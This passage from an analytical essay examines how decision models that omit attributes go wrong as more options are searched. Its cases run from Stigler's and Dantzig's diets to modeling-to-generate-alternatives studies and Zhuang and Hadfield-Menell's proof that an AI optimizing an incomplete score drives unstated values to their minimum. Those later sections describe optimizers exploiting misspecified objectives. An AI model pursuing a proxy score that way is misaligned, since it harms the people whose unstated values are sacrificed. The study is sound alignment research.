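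That study shows only a correlation, but in a later one the researchers presented the same options as moral to some people and as non-moral to others. They also looked for signs of the feeling in people's behavior, not just in what they said. When people decided between morally relevant options on a screen, they looked less at the one they later rejected. After making moral choices, people in Western cultures tended to pick a greater variety of things in an unrelated task. The researchers think these people may have been reasserting their freedom to choose.

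In all of these decisions, participants were shown the option they rejected, so the results can't show that they would have left it off a list they wrote themselves. The results do suggest that people may pay little attention to an unacceptable option even when someone else presents it.

*Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, by Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, similarly distinguishes considering a possibility from regarding it as relevant. After a bad presentation, the speakers may think it relevant that they could have prepared more. They can also imagine a tornado interrupting the talk if asked, but will still think that possibility pointless to consider. A manager who sees a bribe listed as an option may treat it similarly.

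The psychologist Lee Roy Beach described this kind of screening in image theory, which he developed with Terence Mitchell in the 1980s. In their account, people first check whether an option is compatible with their principles, goals and plans. They add up its violations, giving more weight to serious ones, and reject it if the total passes a threshold. They ignore the option's attractions at this stage. If more than one option survives, they compare the survivors on their merits.

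Suppose a planner at the waste authority gives a weight of 3 to deceiving residents, 3 to bribery and 1 to sending lorries past homes at night, and rejects any option whose weights total more than 2. A riverside scheme with night-time lorries totals 1, so it stays on the list. The secret scheme totals 3, so the planner drops it without counting the £4 million it would save.

In symbols, if wₖ is the weight of principle k, and vₖ(a) is 1 when option a violates it and 0 otherwise, the planner rejects a when

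w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … > T

Every surviving option then has a total between 0 and T. If these principles were the only omitted attributes, and the planner valued them on the same scale as the stated objective, the surviving options could differ by at most T on those principles, so the authority could lose at most T by leaving them out.

So image theory would supply the narrow range the argument needs only under strong assumptions. People may screen with weights that differ from how much they really care. Principles also come in degrees, so a planner who treats every misleading leaflet as acceptable will let through some that are much more misleading than others. And some omitted attributes, such as smell, are not matters of principle.

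### When it is reasonable not to look

Seidman (2020), in *Reasons Not to Consider Our Options*, argues that a person can have good reasons not to consider an option even when it is the one they have most reason to choose. Ruling out options before weighing them may therefore be more than a mental shortcut that usually happens to work.

Seidman's most interesting cases involve losses that no gain of the same kind can make up for. Someone who sells their grandmother's wedding ring for a high price can't buy anything that replaces it, whereas a builder who loses £1 million on one contract can earn it back on the next. Seidman thinks people who stand to lose something like the ring may reasonably start with "no-regrets" options, and should move on to others only when the drawbacks of sticking with those have become intolerable.

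People don't usually think of ruling out options before weighing them as a restriction. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, which draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, gives the example of deciding how to spend free time. People may consider a walk or a film but not setting fire to parked cars, and nobody normally calls this a lack of imagination.

Seidman's argument is about what is reasonable and doesn't predict what people will do. But if people do deliberate this way, they will keep to their limits only while they have tolerable options within them. The waste authority might consider only open schemes while it has three decent ones. If the council refused all three and rubbish was piling up in the streets, someone might well suggest telling the residents less. The options being considered would then vary more in openness, just as the authority was running out of time.

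His argument also allows that an excluded option may have been the best one. The guarantee in the previous section does not cover this loss, because it applies only to comparisons between the recommended option and the others on the menu. An authority that kept to its limits would never learn from its table whether an excluded option was better, or by how much.

### Are the remaining options alike?

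All this makes it likely that people leave out some options because those options break norms. The argument also depends on the remaining options being similar on the attributes the model omits, which the experiments were not designed to measure. Smaldino and Richerson (2012) point out in *The Origins of Options* that most research on decisions gives people options that the researchers chose in advance. Such research can't show which options the participants would have considered on their own.

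The dental experiment comes fairly close, and its results are mixed. People liked most of the foods that came to mind, but 13% were below the midpoint in general liking, and one bad option is enough to widen the range. Participants still ended up with foods they liked, partly because liking and suitability had almost no correlation across the foods they listed (0.07), so a disliked food was hardly any more likely to suit the restrictions than a liked one. Dishonest schemes are different because people are tempted by them precisely when they save money or time, as the secret scheme did.

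Morris and colleagues also ran experiments in which they knew every possible option. Participants first learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, so the points were irrelevant. Months that had been worth more still came to mind more often. I calculate from the fitted slopes that, in the first three of these experiments, the odds of coming to mind were about 25% to 40% higher for the highest-value month than for the lowest.

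But the very worst months also came to mind more often than that trend would predict. Extreme options, good or bad, seem easier to remember. If the old points stand for an omitted attribute, the options people considered were better on average but did not clearly cover a narrower range. Similarly, a dishonest scheme that caused a scandal ten years ago might be one of the first a planner thinks of, though the planner may reject it at once.

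People also disagree about which options are unacceptable. In the study by Kouchaki and colleagues, some participants thought that smoking marijuana or owning guns was a moral issue and others did not. When a team pools its ideas, one member who doesn't share a norm can suggest an option that most of the others never would. The others may object, or they may assume that the person who suggested it has already checked that it is acceptable.

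### Other explanations for the good advice

Even if the options on real menus are similar, norms may not be the main reason. Incomplete models could also give good advice for several other reasons, and these imply different results when the menu gets longer or AI generates it.

The simplest is that menus are short. Suppose that all conceivable schemes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in how open they are, and that the authority picks n of them at random. The average gap between the most and the least open scheme is then

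(n − 1) / (n + 1)

Without norms, the gap averages 0.33 to 0.60 for lists of two to four schemes, and 0.5 for lists of three. In the earlier example a full unit of openness was worth 0.5, so with three schemes the limit on the loss would average 0.25. If norms first removed every scheme below 0.8, the average gap between three schemes would fall to 0.1 and the limit to 0.05. Short lists therefore give some protection, but much less than a strict norm does, and that protection is lost when the list grows.

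Another possibility is that the stated attributes already reflect the missing ones. Dishonest schemes might usually cost more in the end because of lawsuits and delays, so an authority whose model counted those costs properly would reject them even without a column for honesty. This would protect the authority however many schemes it considered. But I doubt this explains much in the case of norms. People rarely need a norm against something that already looks like a bad deal, and they have norms against bribery partly because bribes often work.

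The law and an organisation's mandate also remove options. An authority with no power to build outside its district won't score sites there, and its lawyers would stop a bribe even if the planners did not. Unlike tacit constraints, many of these limits are written down, so a team could give them to the person or AI that draws up the list. But legal limits and mandates can't explain why schemes that are legal but shabby are also missing, such as holding the public meeting on a weekday morning when few residents can come.

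Analysts may also repair their models as they work. If the bribe came out on top, an analyst would probably conclude that something was missing, add a column for honesty and recalculate. The final table would not show this change. The finished analyses that Kusumastuti and John tested may have gone through many such repairs, which would make the original models look more complete than they were. But a repair depends on somebody noticing that the answer looks wrong. Most people will notice a bribe, though they may see a scheme as a welcome saving if its effects are hidden in the small print.

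Finally, a person usually makes the decision, so an analysis can recommend a terrible option without doing harm if the head of the authority reads the recommendation and rejects it. That protection also depends on the head seeing what is wrong, and it comes late, when there may be little time to look for something better. Where people do rule out options early, they also save themselves the work of catching a bad recommendation and finding a better option.

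These explanations are compatible, and several probably apply to most real decisions. Early drafts would help show how much each one contributes. If norms rule out dishonest schemes before the scoring, those schemes should be rare even in people's first private notes. If analysts are repairing their models, the schemes should appear in early tables, followed by a new column. If the final decision maker rejects the schemes, they should still be in the last table. If the law is responsible, the drafts should contain few illegal schemes but plenty that are legal but dishonest.

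### Good options go missing too

People leave out good options as well as bad ones. In 1987 the psychologist Charles Gettys and colleagues found that people missed many good options when generating possible actions. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) addresses this problem by using people's objectives to help them think of more options. People can miss good options because they think of what they usually like, as in the dental experiment, where a third of the foods that came to mind were below the midpoint for suitability. Morris and colleagues accept that people who rely on past value will sometimes miss the best choice in unusual circumstances.

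The absence of bribes from a list of three schemes is weak evidence that a norm kept them off, because almost everything else is absent too. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of someone who doesn't respond to a problem by learning organic chemistry. The idea never occurred to them, so they never judged it a bad one. To show that norms are responsible, a study would have to find that people miss norm-breaking options more often than acceptable options that are equally useful and familiar.

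Second, the obvious remedy for missing good options is to search harder, but that may also bring in bad ones. Prompting people with their stated objectives makes sense if they have overlooked a cheap and quiet site. But dishonest schemes can also cut costs, so a team that keeps asking itself how to cut costs may find them. Members' scruples may still stop them from suggesting such a scheme, but these studies did not measure how well those scruples hold up over a long search.

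People also sometimes think of norm-breaking options, which is why laws against bribery are needed. The psychological evidence supports a tendency to leave such options out. This can make them rare when people list only a few options, but it doesn't guarantee that they are absent.

None of the studies described here compares a list of options that people wrote with an unfiltered list for the same decision. A researcher could do this by asking planning teams to list options for a real problem, then building a second list from every physically possible combination of actions. Judges who did not know where each option came from could then rate all of them for honesty, fairness and other attributes the model omits. If the argument is right, the ratings should vary much less on the planners' list, even when the two lists are the same length. The researcher could also score both lists on the stated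 objective alone and see how much value is lost by taking the top-scoring option from each.

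## What happened when computers first generated the options?

Since the 1940s, operations researchers have searched through far more plans than any person could list. Their main tool was linear programming, in which people specify the ingredients and state the limits, and a calculation finds the cheapest or most profitable plan within those limits. Some of the early plans were absurd, and they show which options people had been leaving off their own lists without noticing.

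### The cheapest adequate diet

Stigler (1945), in *The Cost of Subsistence*, worked out how cheaply a person could buy enough calories, protein, minerals and vitamins. Other researchers had recommended many "low-cost" diets, but as far as he knew nobody had found the minimum cost. He took the prices of 77 foods and the recommended amounts of nine nutrients, and by trial and error arrived at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. Willis and Petraglia (1987), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, give the daily ration as about 16 ounces of flour, 12 of beans, 5 of cabbage, 2 of evaporated milk and 1 of spinach.

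Stigler did not expect anyone to follow his diet. Professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, he explains that the dieticians took account of taste, variety, the prestige of different foods and other cultural matters. His model omitted all of these attributes, and the dieticians were willing to spend at least as much on them as on his entire diet.

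To write the problem as a linear program, let x₁ to x₇₇ be the dollars spent per day on each food, aᵢⱼ the amount of nutrient i in a dollar's worth of food j, and bᵢ the daily minimum of nutrient i.

Minimize x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₇

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ,₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for each of the nine nutrients, with no x below zero

Stigler had no method for solving this exactly. The mathematician George Dantzig devised one, the simplex method, and in 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested it on Stigler's data. According to *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990), the calculation took nine clerks with desk calculators about 120 person-days. The exact minimum was $39.69, 24 cents below Stigler's figure, and the diet included a little beef liver instead of evaporated milk.

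With nine nutrient requirements, the cheapest diet never needs more than nine foods. Suppose a diet contains ten. The shopper can always buy more of some foods and less of others while keeping all nine nutrient totals the same, because this means solving nine equations with ten unknowns. If the swap raises the cost, the opposite swap lowers it, so the shopper can always choose a direction that doesn't raise the cost and continue until one food is gone. The remaining nine foods are as nourishing as the original ten and no more expensive. The cheapest diet can need fewer than nine foods, as it did here, because a nutrient that comes out above its minimum does not constrain the diet.

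Leaving variety out of the model therefore favoured plans with little of it, because the cheapest plans sit at the corners of the range of possible plans, where most of the amounts are zero, and the simplex method searches only the corners. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in a textbook example, *Optimized Diet*. A restaurant owner must add enough vegetables to each dish to meet new rules on vitamin A, vitamin C and fibre. Carrots cost €0.75 a kilo and cabbage €0.50, but the cellar is full of unsaleable pickled cucumbers that the owner values at €0.15 a kilo. The cheapest solution adds 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber to every dish.

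### Dantzig goes on a diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and he decided to let its IBM 701 computer choose his meals. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Because diets leave people hungry, he told the program to maximize fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods and asked his wife, Anne, to cook whatever the program chose.

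| Day | What stood out in the plan | What was wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar a water content of zero, so all its weight counted as filling | Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food |
| 2 | 200 bouillon cubes a day | The model had no upper limit on salt | He allowed at most three cubes a day |
| 3 | Two pounds of bran a day | Anne doubted he would make it to the hospital | They capped the bran |
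| 4 | Two pounds of blackstrap molasses a day | It had much the same nutrients as the bran | Anne ended the experiment |

These quantities come from Dantzig's own article, but retellings vary. *Optimized Diet* has him drinking only several litres of vinegar. Dantzig published the story almost forty years after the event and told it as a funny story, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the exact numbers, which may not be reliable.

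The model accounted for fullness, but the data had the wrong value for vinegar. A person planning meals from the same data would probably never have noticed the error, because nobody considers drinking vinegar by the gallon. The computer searched all the amounts, and the plan that relied on the error ranked highest.

The bouillon cubes were a different case because the model lacked an attribute. Dantzig mixed four cubes in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. He rang his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt. The doctor replied that they didn't need one, since most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The salt limit was a tacit constraint, and leaving it unstated was safe while people with ordinary sense chose the meals, but not once a computer did.

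Dantzig discovered each limit only when a plan broke it. He couldn't tell from the second plan that bran needed a limit, because that plan used the cubes instead. When he and Anne capped the bran, the next plan contained a close substitute, a pattern that AI researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy.

The computer's plans were still useful. Anne thought the first one was "a bit weird but conceivable", apart from the vinegar. After the molasses plan, she went through all the menus, picked the ideas she liked and used them to design a diet for her husband, without needing anyone to write down a limit on salt. He lost 22 pounds.

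### Farms that grow only one crop

Agricultural economists ran into a similar problem on a larger scale. They used linear programs to predict what farmers in a region would plant and how a new policy would change that. Willis and Petraglia report that the models usually predicted much more specialization than farmers practiced. When a model has only a few binding limits, its best plan includes only a few crops, for the same reason that the diet was limited to nine foods.

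Modellers responded by adding limits. In 1961 Richard Day put upper and lower bounds on how much of each crop a region could produce. In 1978 Meister, Chen and Heady suggested adding rules about crop rotation. Willis and Petraglia describe most such limits as "ad hoc contrivances" that force a model's answers to resemble what farmers already do.

Howitt (1991), in *Positive Mathematical Programming*, uses a five-acre farm with two crops to explain what is wrong with this remedy. Wheat is more profitable than oats, yet farmers plant three acres of wheat and two of oats. Suppose wheat earns $100 an acre after costs and oats earn $60. A linear model assigns all five acres to wheat. If the modeller caps wheat at three acres, the model matches the real farm, but only because the modeller has entered the observed acreage as a limit. If a higher wheat price then adds $10 an acre to what wheat earns,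 the capped model still assigns it three acres.

Howitt's alternative is to treat the farmers' behaviour as evidence of a cost that the model lacks. If they stop at three acres, the last acre of wheat must be worth no more to them than an acre of oats, perhaps because it has poorer soil, because their machinery is already busy or because relying on one crop is risky. Assume that the profit on each further acre falls steadily. It must then average $100 over three acres and reach $60 at the third, which gives

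profit on the next acre of wheat = 140 − 26.7 × acres already planted

Without a cap, farmers in this model plant three acres at the old price. At the new price they plant about 3.4, because they now gain by moving a little land out of oats.

A cap can hide a missing attribute without supplying it, and it gives wrong results when circumstances change. Howitt's method recovers some of what is missing, but it needs a record of what people chose when they faced the same decision. It also attributes every gap between the model and the farm to rising costs, although part of the gap may have other causes. Overspecialized farm models are not evidence about norms, because planting only wheat isn't shameful. They support the more general point that a search on a few stated objectives finds plans that people would not have listed.

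### When the best plan looks inferior

Dantzig and the farm modellers fixed their models by adding one limit at a time. In 1979, the engineer E. Downey Brill argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that planners should instead change how they use the models.

By then many planners knew that a single objective was too few. They built models with several objectives and considered only the noninferior plans. A plan is inferior if some other plan is at least as good on every stated objective and better on at least one. Brill pointed out that when a model omits something, the best plan may be among the inferior ones. Discarding them is then unsafe, even though it doesn't require planners to decide how much each objective matters.

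We can check this with the waste authority example. Suppose a fourth site, a disused railway yard, becomes available, and we compare it with the junction, which ranked first in the original analysis.

| Site | Cost | Homes within earshot | Lorry trip | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | £44m | 115 | 9 km | 65 |
| Railway yard | £45m | 120 | 10 km | 57.7 |

The yard is slightly worse on all three attributes, so it is inferior, and no set of positive weights can put it ahead of the junction. But suppose the wind at the yard carries the smell away from the town. On the authority's scale, 20 points are worth £4 million, so the yard's deficit of 7.3 points is worth about £1.5 million. If the authority would pay more than that to spare the town the smell, the yard is the better site, and an analyst would be wrong to delete it for being inferior.

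This is a more serious problem than rough weights. An analyst who is unsure of the weights can try several sets and see which sites win, but the yard will not win under any of them. The usual defence of rough weights assumes somebody has already removed the dominated options, and Brill argues that removing them can be a mistake.

He concluded that optimization models should generate plans for people to evaluate and develop, and should prompt ideas people would not otherwise have had.

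### Asking for plans that are good and different

The technique that came out of this is modeling to generate alternatives. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, set out the original version, which Brill had named Hop, Skip, Jump. It has four steps:

1. Solve the model in the ordinary way and note the lowest possible cost, c*.
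2. Choose a tolerance, meaning the extra cost, t, that would be acceptable.
3. Stop minimizing cost and make it a limit, so that no plan may cost more than c* + t. Within that limit, minimize the total use of every activity that appeared in the first plan.
4. Repeat step 3, each time adding the activities from the newest plan to those being minimized, until there are enough plans or no new ones appear.

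In symbols, if K is the set of activities used in any earlier plan, each new plan comes from solving

Minimize the sum of xₖ over all k in K

subject to total cost ≤ c* + t and all the original limits

The third step searches for plans that differ from those already found. It can turn up an inferior plan, because a plan no longer has to be the best on anything the model measures, only good enough.

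Willis and Petraglia tried this on Stigler's diet. The cheapest diet cost 10.86 cents a day. With a tolerance of about 10%, the first three alternatives were as follows.

| Diet | Foods | Cents spent on foods from earlier diets |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | Wheat flour, beef liver, cabbage, spinach, navy beans | – |
| Alternative 1 | Wheat flour, corn meal, evaporated milk, lard, cabbage, spinach | 5.92 |
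| Alternative 2 | Wheat flour, cheddar, cabbage, potatoes, spinach, lima beans | 7.12 |
| Alternative 3 | Wheat flour, wheat cereal, beef liver, cabbage, spinach, navy beans | 8.40 |

For about a penny more a day, someone could eat cheese and potatoes instead of just over a pound of navy beans. By the sixth alternative, 82% of the money went to foods that had already appeared, so the method was producing little that was new. With a tolerance of only 2%, that share was 95% by then. A diet with none of the original five foods would cost 40% more than the minimum.

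The program had no information about taste, and it offered lard before cheddar. The alternatives differ in their ingredients, so they probably differ in taste too, but the method does not aim at better-tasting diets. It relies on a person to look at the list and pick the option they prefer.

Brill, Chang and Hopkins tested the method on land-use planning in a 1982 paper, also called *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*. A regional planning commission supplied the problem, and the activities were the acres given to each use in each part of the region. The method produced plans that did well on all the modelled objectives but used the land in drastically different ways. Chang and colleagues add that the plans differed on an issue the model left out. So a model's stated objectives can leave a great deal undecided, even when its solution looks precise. The test does not show that planners would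 have picked a better plan from the longer list.

### Residents and 56,050 energy systems

For decades researchers mostly generated alternatives without showing them to the people affected. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) showed alternatives to residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement on Svalbard that has closed its coal plant and now runs on diesel. They computed 56,050 workable energy systems for the town, costing up to 125% more than the cheapest one. Over five days in March 2024, they invited 126 residents, about 5% of the population, to design a system on a screen.

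Each resident moved five sliders, for wind power, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. The program allowed only combinations that would keep the town supplied, and it displayed their effects on prices, emissions, land use, the view and the town's vulnerability to interruptions. Most residents chose a good deal of solar power and hydrogen storage, although the cheapest design used little of either. The median design cost 91% more than the cheapest.

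But when the researchers asked directly how much extra cost was acceptable, the median answer was 15%. Residents may not have seen the cost as their own, because the Norwegian government heavily subsidises the settlement. They also had little time to learn the system. Most sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody read the information sheet. The 91% is therefore an unreliable estimate of what people would actually pay for things a cost model omits.

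Some of the limits in this study were explicit. The researchers left out coal because of political decisions about Norway's climate targets, and they left out nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too big for the town. Several residents asked for one or the other anyway. People who didn't set a limit may disagree with it, and these residents could object only because they noticed that an option was missing.

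In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) combined the technique with decision analysis in a case study of the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. They first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and a climate campaigner, about what mattered to them, and turned the answers into 11 attributes. These ranged from investment cost to the number of lorries delivering fuel and other resources to the campus.

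The researchers then used the attributes to search for alternatives. For each attribute they could break down by technology, they made one group of the technologies that raise it most and another of those that raise it least. They had the program use as much or as little of each group as the cost limit allowed. This produced 691 alternatives, which they scored with weights from a second round of interviews.

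Searching by people's own objectives more reliably produces alternatives that differ in ways people care about. But the final ranking again comes from a formula, now applied to 691 options instead of three or four. Anything the interviews missed may vary more across so many options, and by the guarantee given earlier, the possible loss rises with that variation. Bergup and colleagues reduced the risk by prompting people with a master list of objectives, which helps with things people forget. The list is less likely to help with things that nobody mentions because no past proposal has raised them.

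### What the method assumes

Modeling to generate alternatives removes the protection that a short list of similar options provides. It is designed to produce a wider range of options, including ones that differ on attributes nobody has measured, and it relies on a person to choose well among them.

That person has to be able to see what is wrong with a bad option. The problem with 200 bouillon cubes is obvious, but a dishonest saving in the small print is easier to miss. The number of options also matters. Willis and Petraglia recommend presenting only a handful, citing the psychologist George Miller's work on how little people can hold in mind at once. They warn that if analysts pick the handful by eye, their own preferences will shape it. Bergup and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants found a large set of alternatives hard to interpret.

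An acceptable option must also lie within the tolerance, and the algebra of the guarantee shows how wide that tolerance has to be. Let a be the plan with the highest stated score and b the plan that is really best. Since b is at least as good as a overall,

S(a) − S(b) ≤ O(b) − O(a)

When the stated objective is cost, the best plan can therefore cost more than the cheapest one, by up to the value of its advantages on the omitted attributes. A tolerance below that amount may exclude it. Stigler's dieticians would have needed a tolerance of 100% to 200% to find their own diets on the list, whereas Willis and Petraglia used 2% and 10%. In Longyearbyen, a tolerance of 15% would have been about right if residents meant what they said, but would have excluded more than half of the designs they actually chose.

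A very wide tolerance only partly solves the problem, because it lets in more bad plans along with the good ones and gives people more to check.

These programs also had a safeguard, because people wrote the list of ingredients. Stigler's model could combine 77 foods in any amounts, but it could not include stealing them, because theft was not one of the 77 variables. Dantzig's list of 500 foods was looser, and it included vinegar and bouillon cubes because they are good foods in small amounts. In all of these cases the computer chose only the quantities, and people had already applied their unstated limits when they chose the kinds of action it could combine.

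## How does the cost of an omitted attribute grow as more options are searched?

A computer that invents kinds of action, and not just quantities, can add options unlike any of those previously considered. It can also examine so many options that the highest-scoring one has an extreme score. These two changes often occur together, but they cause different problems, and a more extreme score can be harmless.

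### One unusual option

In the earlier example of sites A, B and C, the model left out openness (Z), and site A was best. Suppose a computer now adds site E, which is even more secretive than site D.

| Site | M (stated) | Z (omitted) | V = M + 0.5Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.150 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.900 |

The analysis recommends site E, and the authority loses 0.25 compared with site A. With the original three sites, it could have lost at most 0.025.

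Site E scores 0.15 higher than site A on the stated objective but 0.80 lower on openness, a loss worth 0.40. To be as good as site A overall, it would need a stated score of 1.10, and the scale stops at 1. So no scheme as secretive as site E can be as good as site A, yet the model will rank such a scheme above site A whenever its stated score is above 0.70.

Adding a hundred more sites like A, B and C would not have done this damage. If they all scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on openness, the authority could still lose at most 0.025. A longer list matters here because it is more likely to include an exception. If one in every 1,000 schemes a computer proposes is secretive, a list of five will include at least one secretive scheme about 0.5% of the time, and a list of 1,000 will do so about 63% of the time.

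### Searching harder among the same kinds of option

Suppose the kinds of scheme stay the same and only the number examined grows. Each scheme is an independent draw of M and Z, which have correlation r and each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As before, V = M + wZ, where w is the value of one unit of Z in units of M.

Any Z of this kind can be split into a part that goes with M and a part that doesn't:

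Z = rM + √(1 − r²) × e

Here e is also standard normal and is independent of M. The analysis picks the scheme with the highest M, which carries no information about e, so e averages zero for the winner. If mₙ is the expected highest M among n schemes, then for the winner

expected Z = r × mₙ

expected V = mₙ + w × r × mₙ = (1 + wr) × mₙ

A scheme picked at random has an expected V of zero, so this is also the average gain from searching. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive an equivalent formula for all options above a high threshold.

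The expected maximum grows slowly, from 1.16 for five options to 3.24 for 1,000. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 4.86 for a million.

| Schemes searched | Highest stated score, mₙ | True value if w = 1, r = −0.5 | True value if w = 3, r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | −2.43 |

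If r is zero, the true value equals the highest stated score, and selection doesn't tend to raise or lower the omitted attribute. Suppose the smell of a plant depends on the wind, and the wind is unrelated to cost, noise or haulage. Then the highest-scoring of a million schemes is no more likely to smell than one picked at random.

When the correlation is negative, searching more options lowers the omitted attribute, but this harms the authority only if the loss outweighs the gain in stated score. If r is −0.5 and w is 1, each extra unit of stated score comes with a loss of half a unit of value from the omitted attribute, so the authority still gains half a unit. If w is 3 instead, the loss is 1.5 units, and the authority would do better to pick a scheme at random.

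The change comes when wr falls below −1. Since r can't be lower than −1, w has to be greater than 1, which means the omitted attribute must matter more than everything in the model put together across the schemes being searched.

Few single attributes are that important, but several minor ones can have the same effect. With more than one omission, the formula becomes

expected V = (1 + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) × mₙ

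Suppose each omitted attribute has a weight of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.2 with the stated score. Each omission then cancels a tenth of the gain from searching, so eight would cancel 80% of it and eleven would make searching harmful. Participants in Bond and colleagues' studies missed between seven and eight relevant objectives on average.

Even when more searching helps, the authority can fall further behind what it could have achieved. Someone who knew each scheme's true value would get, on average,

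√(1 + w² + 2wr) × mₙ

Dividing the authority's result by this gives the correlation between M and V, however many schemes there are. If w is 2 and r is 0, the correlation is 0.45, as in the earlier example of predicting X + 2Y from X alone. The authority gets 45% of the available gain whether there are five schemes or a million. But the value it misses grows from 1.4 with five schemes to 6.0 with a million, because the available gain is larger.

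Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, with bell curves, the correlation between stated score and true value weakens among the highest-scoring options. When w is 1 and r is 0, the correlation is 0.71 across all schemes but only about 0.26 among those with a stated score above 3. This supports showing people several high-scoring plans, as in modeling to generate alternatives, because small differences between top scores are weak evidence of which plan is best.

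All these figures assume that the computer draws schemes at random. Only about one scheme in a billion has a stated score above 6, but an optimizer such as the simplex algorithm could find one without examining a billion others.

### A few dishonest schemes among many honest ones

A bell curve describes honesty poorly, because most schemes are probably honest and a few are not. Suppose 1% of the schemes a computer proposes are dishonest, and dishonesty raises the stated score by one standard deviation on average. Scores still follow a bell curve within each group, honest and dishonest.

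| Schemes searched | Chance that the winner is dishonest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | about 2% |
| 1,000 | about 15% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 50% |

The advantage matters most at high scores. A dishonest scheme is about 12 times as likely as an honest one to score around 3, and 90 times as likely to score around 5. Yet the correlation between honesty and stated score across all the schemes is only about −0.10. An analyst who calculated it might reasonably conclude that honesty had little to do with the result.

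### When everything competes for the same resources

Openness takes staff time and money that the authority could spend on things its model counts, which is one reason to expect a negative correlation between openness and those things among the best schemes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a general model of this competition for resources in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. The person's utility, the total value of a state of the world, rises with every attribute. Resource use, represented by a function C, also rises with every attribute, and a state is possible only if C is zero or less. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps changing the world to raise a score that depends only on the attributes it was given.

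If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its score must be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes, so it would not have settled yet. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since an attribute's lowest possible value may be acceptable.

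They give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. The robot's score includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with 1 for each attribute in the score and 7 for each of the others. If the robot raises revenue and engagement together and takes equally from diversity and well-being, the site goes through these states:

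| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Robot's score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes help because the site had too little revenue and engagement. Later, each small gain in revenue and engagement brings a larger loss of diversity and well-being. The designers would want the robot to stop partway, but its score keeps rising until the end.

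Here the minimum of zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes when the damage has no limit. Choose any level of utility, u, however low. The robot must eventually end up at or below u, whichever attributes its score includes, if two conditions hold:

1. For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. In this setting, that means the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
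2. At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on u and on the robot's score.

The compactness condition is also necessary for the general guarantee, because without it somebody could construct an incomplete score that avoids the result. The condition holds, for example, when benefits and resource use each add up separately across attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the benefit from an attribute per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

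The theorem is strongest where an omitted attribute can get very bad, such as the number of people a plan injures. Openness is more limited, since the authority can't tell the residents less than nothing. The model also assumes that more of any attribute always uses resources. But whether a plant's smell reaches the town depends on the direction of the wind, which uses none, so a robot could lower the plant's cost without sending the smell towards the town. Finally, the model assumes that the robot optimizes until its score is as high as possible, while many real searches stop at the first plan that looks good enough.

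### Levels that nobody should go below

The selection formula treats every unit of Z as equally valuable, which would be a bad mistake if Z is the safety of the drinking water near the plant. A small decline from a very high level of safety may hardly matter, but shorter lorry trips can't make up for dangerous water.

Suppose the lowest acceptable level is two standard deviations below the average, with w = 0.5 and r = −0.5. The formula gives a true value of 0.75 × mₙ, which suggests searching as many schemes as possible. But the chance that the winner has unsafe water rises as follows:

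- 2% for one scheme picked at random
- 6% for the best of five
- about a third for the best of 1,000
- more than two thirds for the best of a million

If safety were independent of the stated score, the chance would stay at 2% throughout. A lowest *possible* level, like zero diversity on the website, limits the loss a search can cause, but when an attribute has a lowest *acceptable* level, a search can do great harm even while the formula predicts an improvement.

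### Rare but enormous savings

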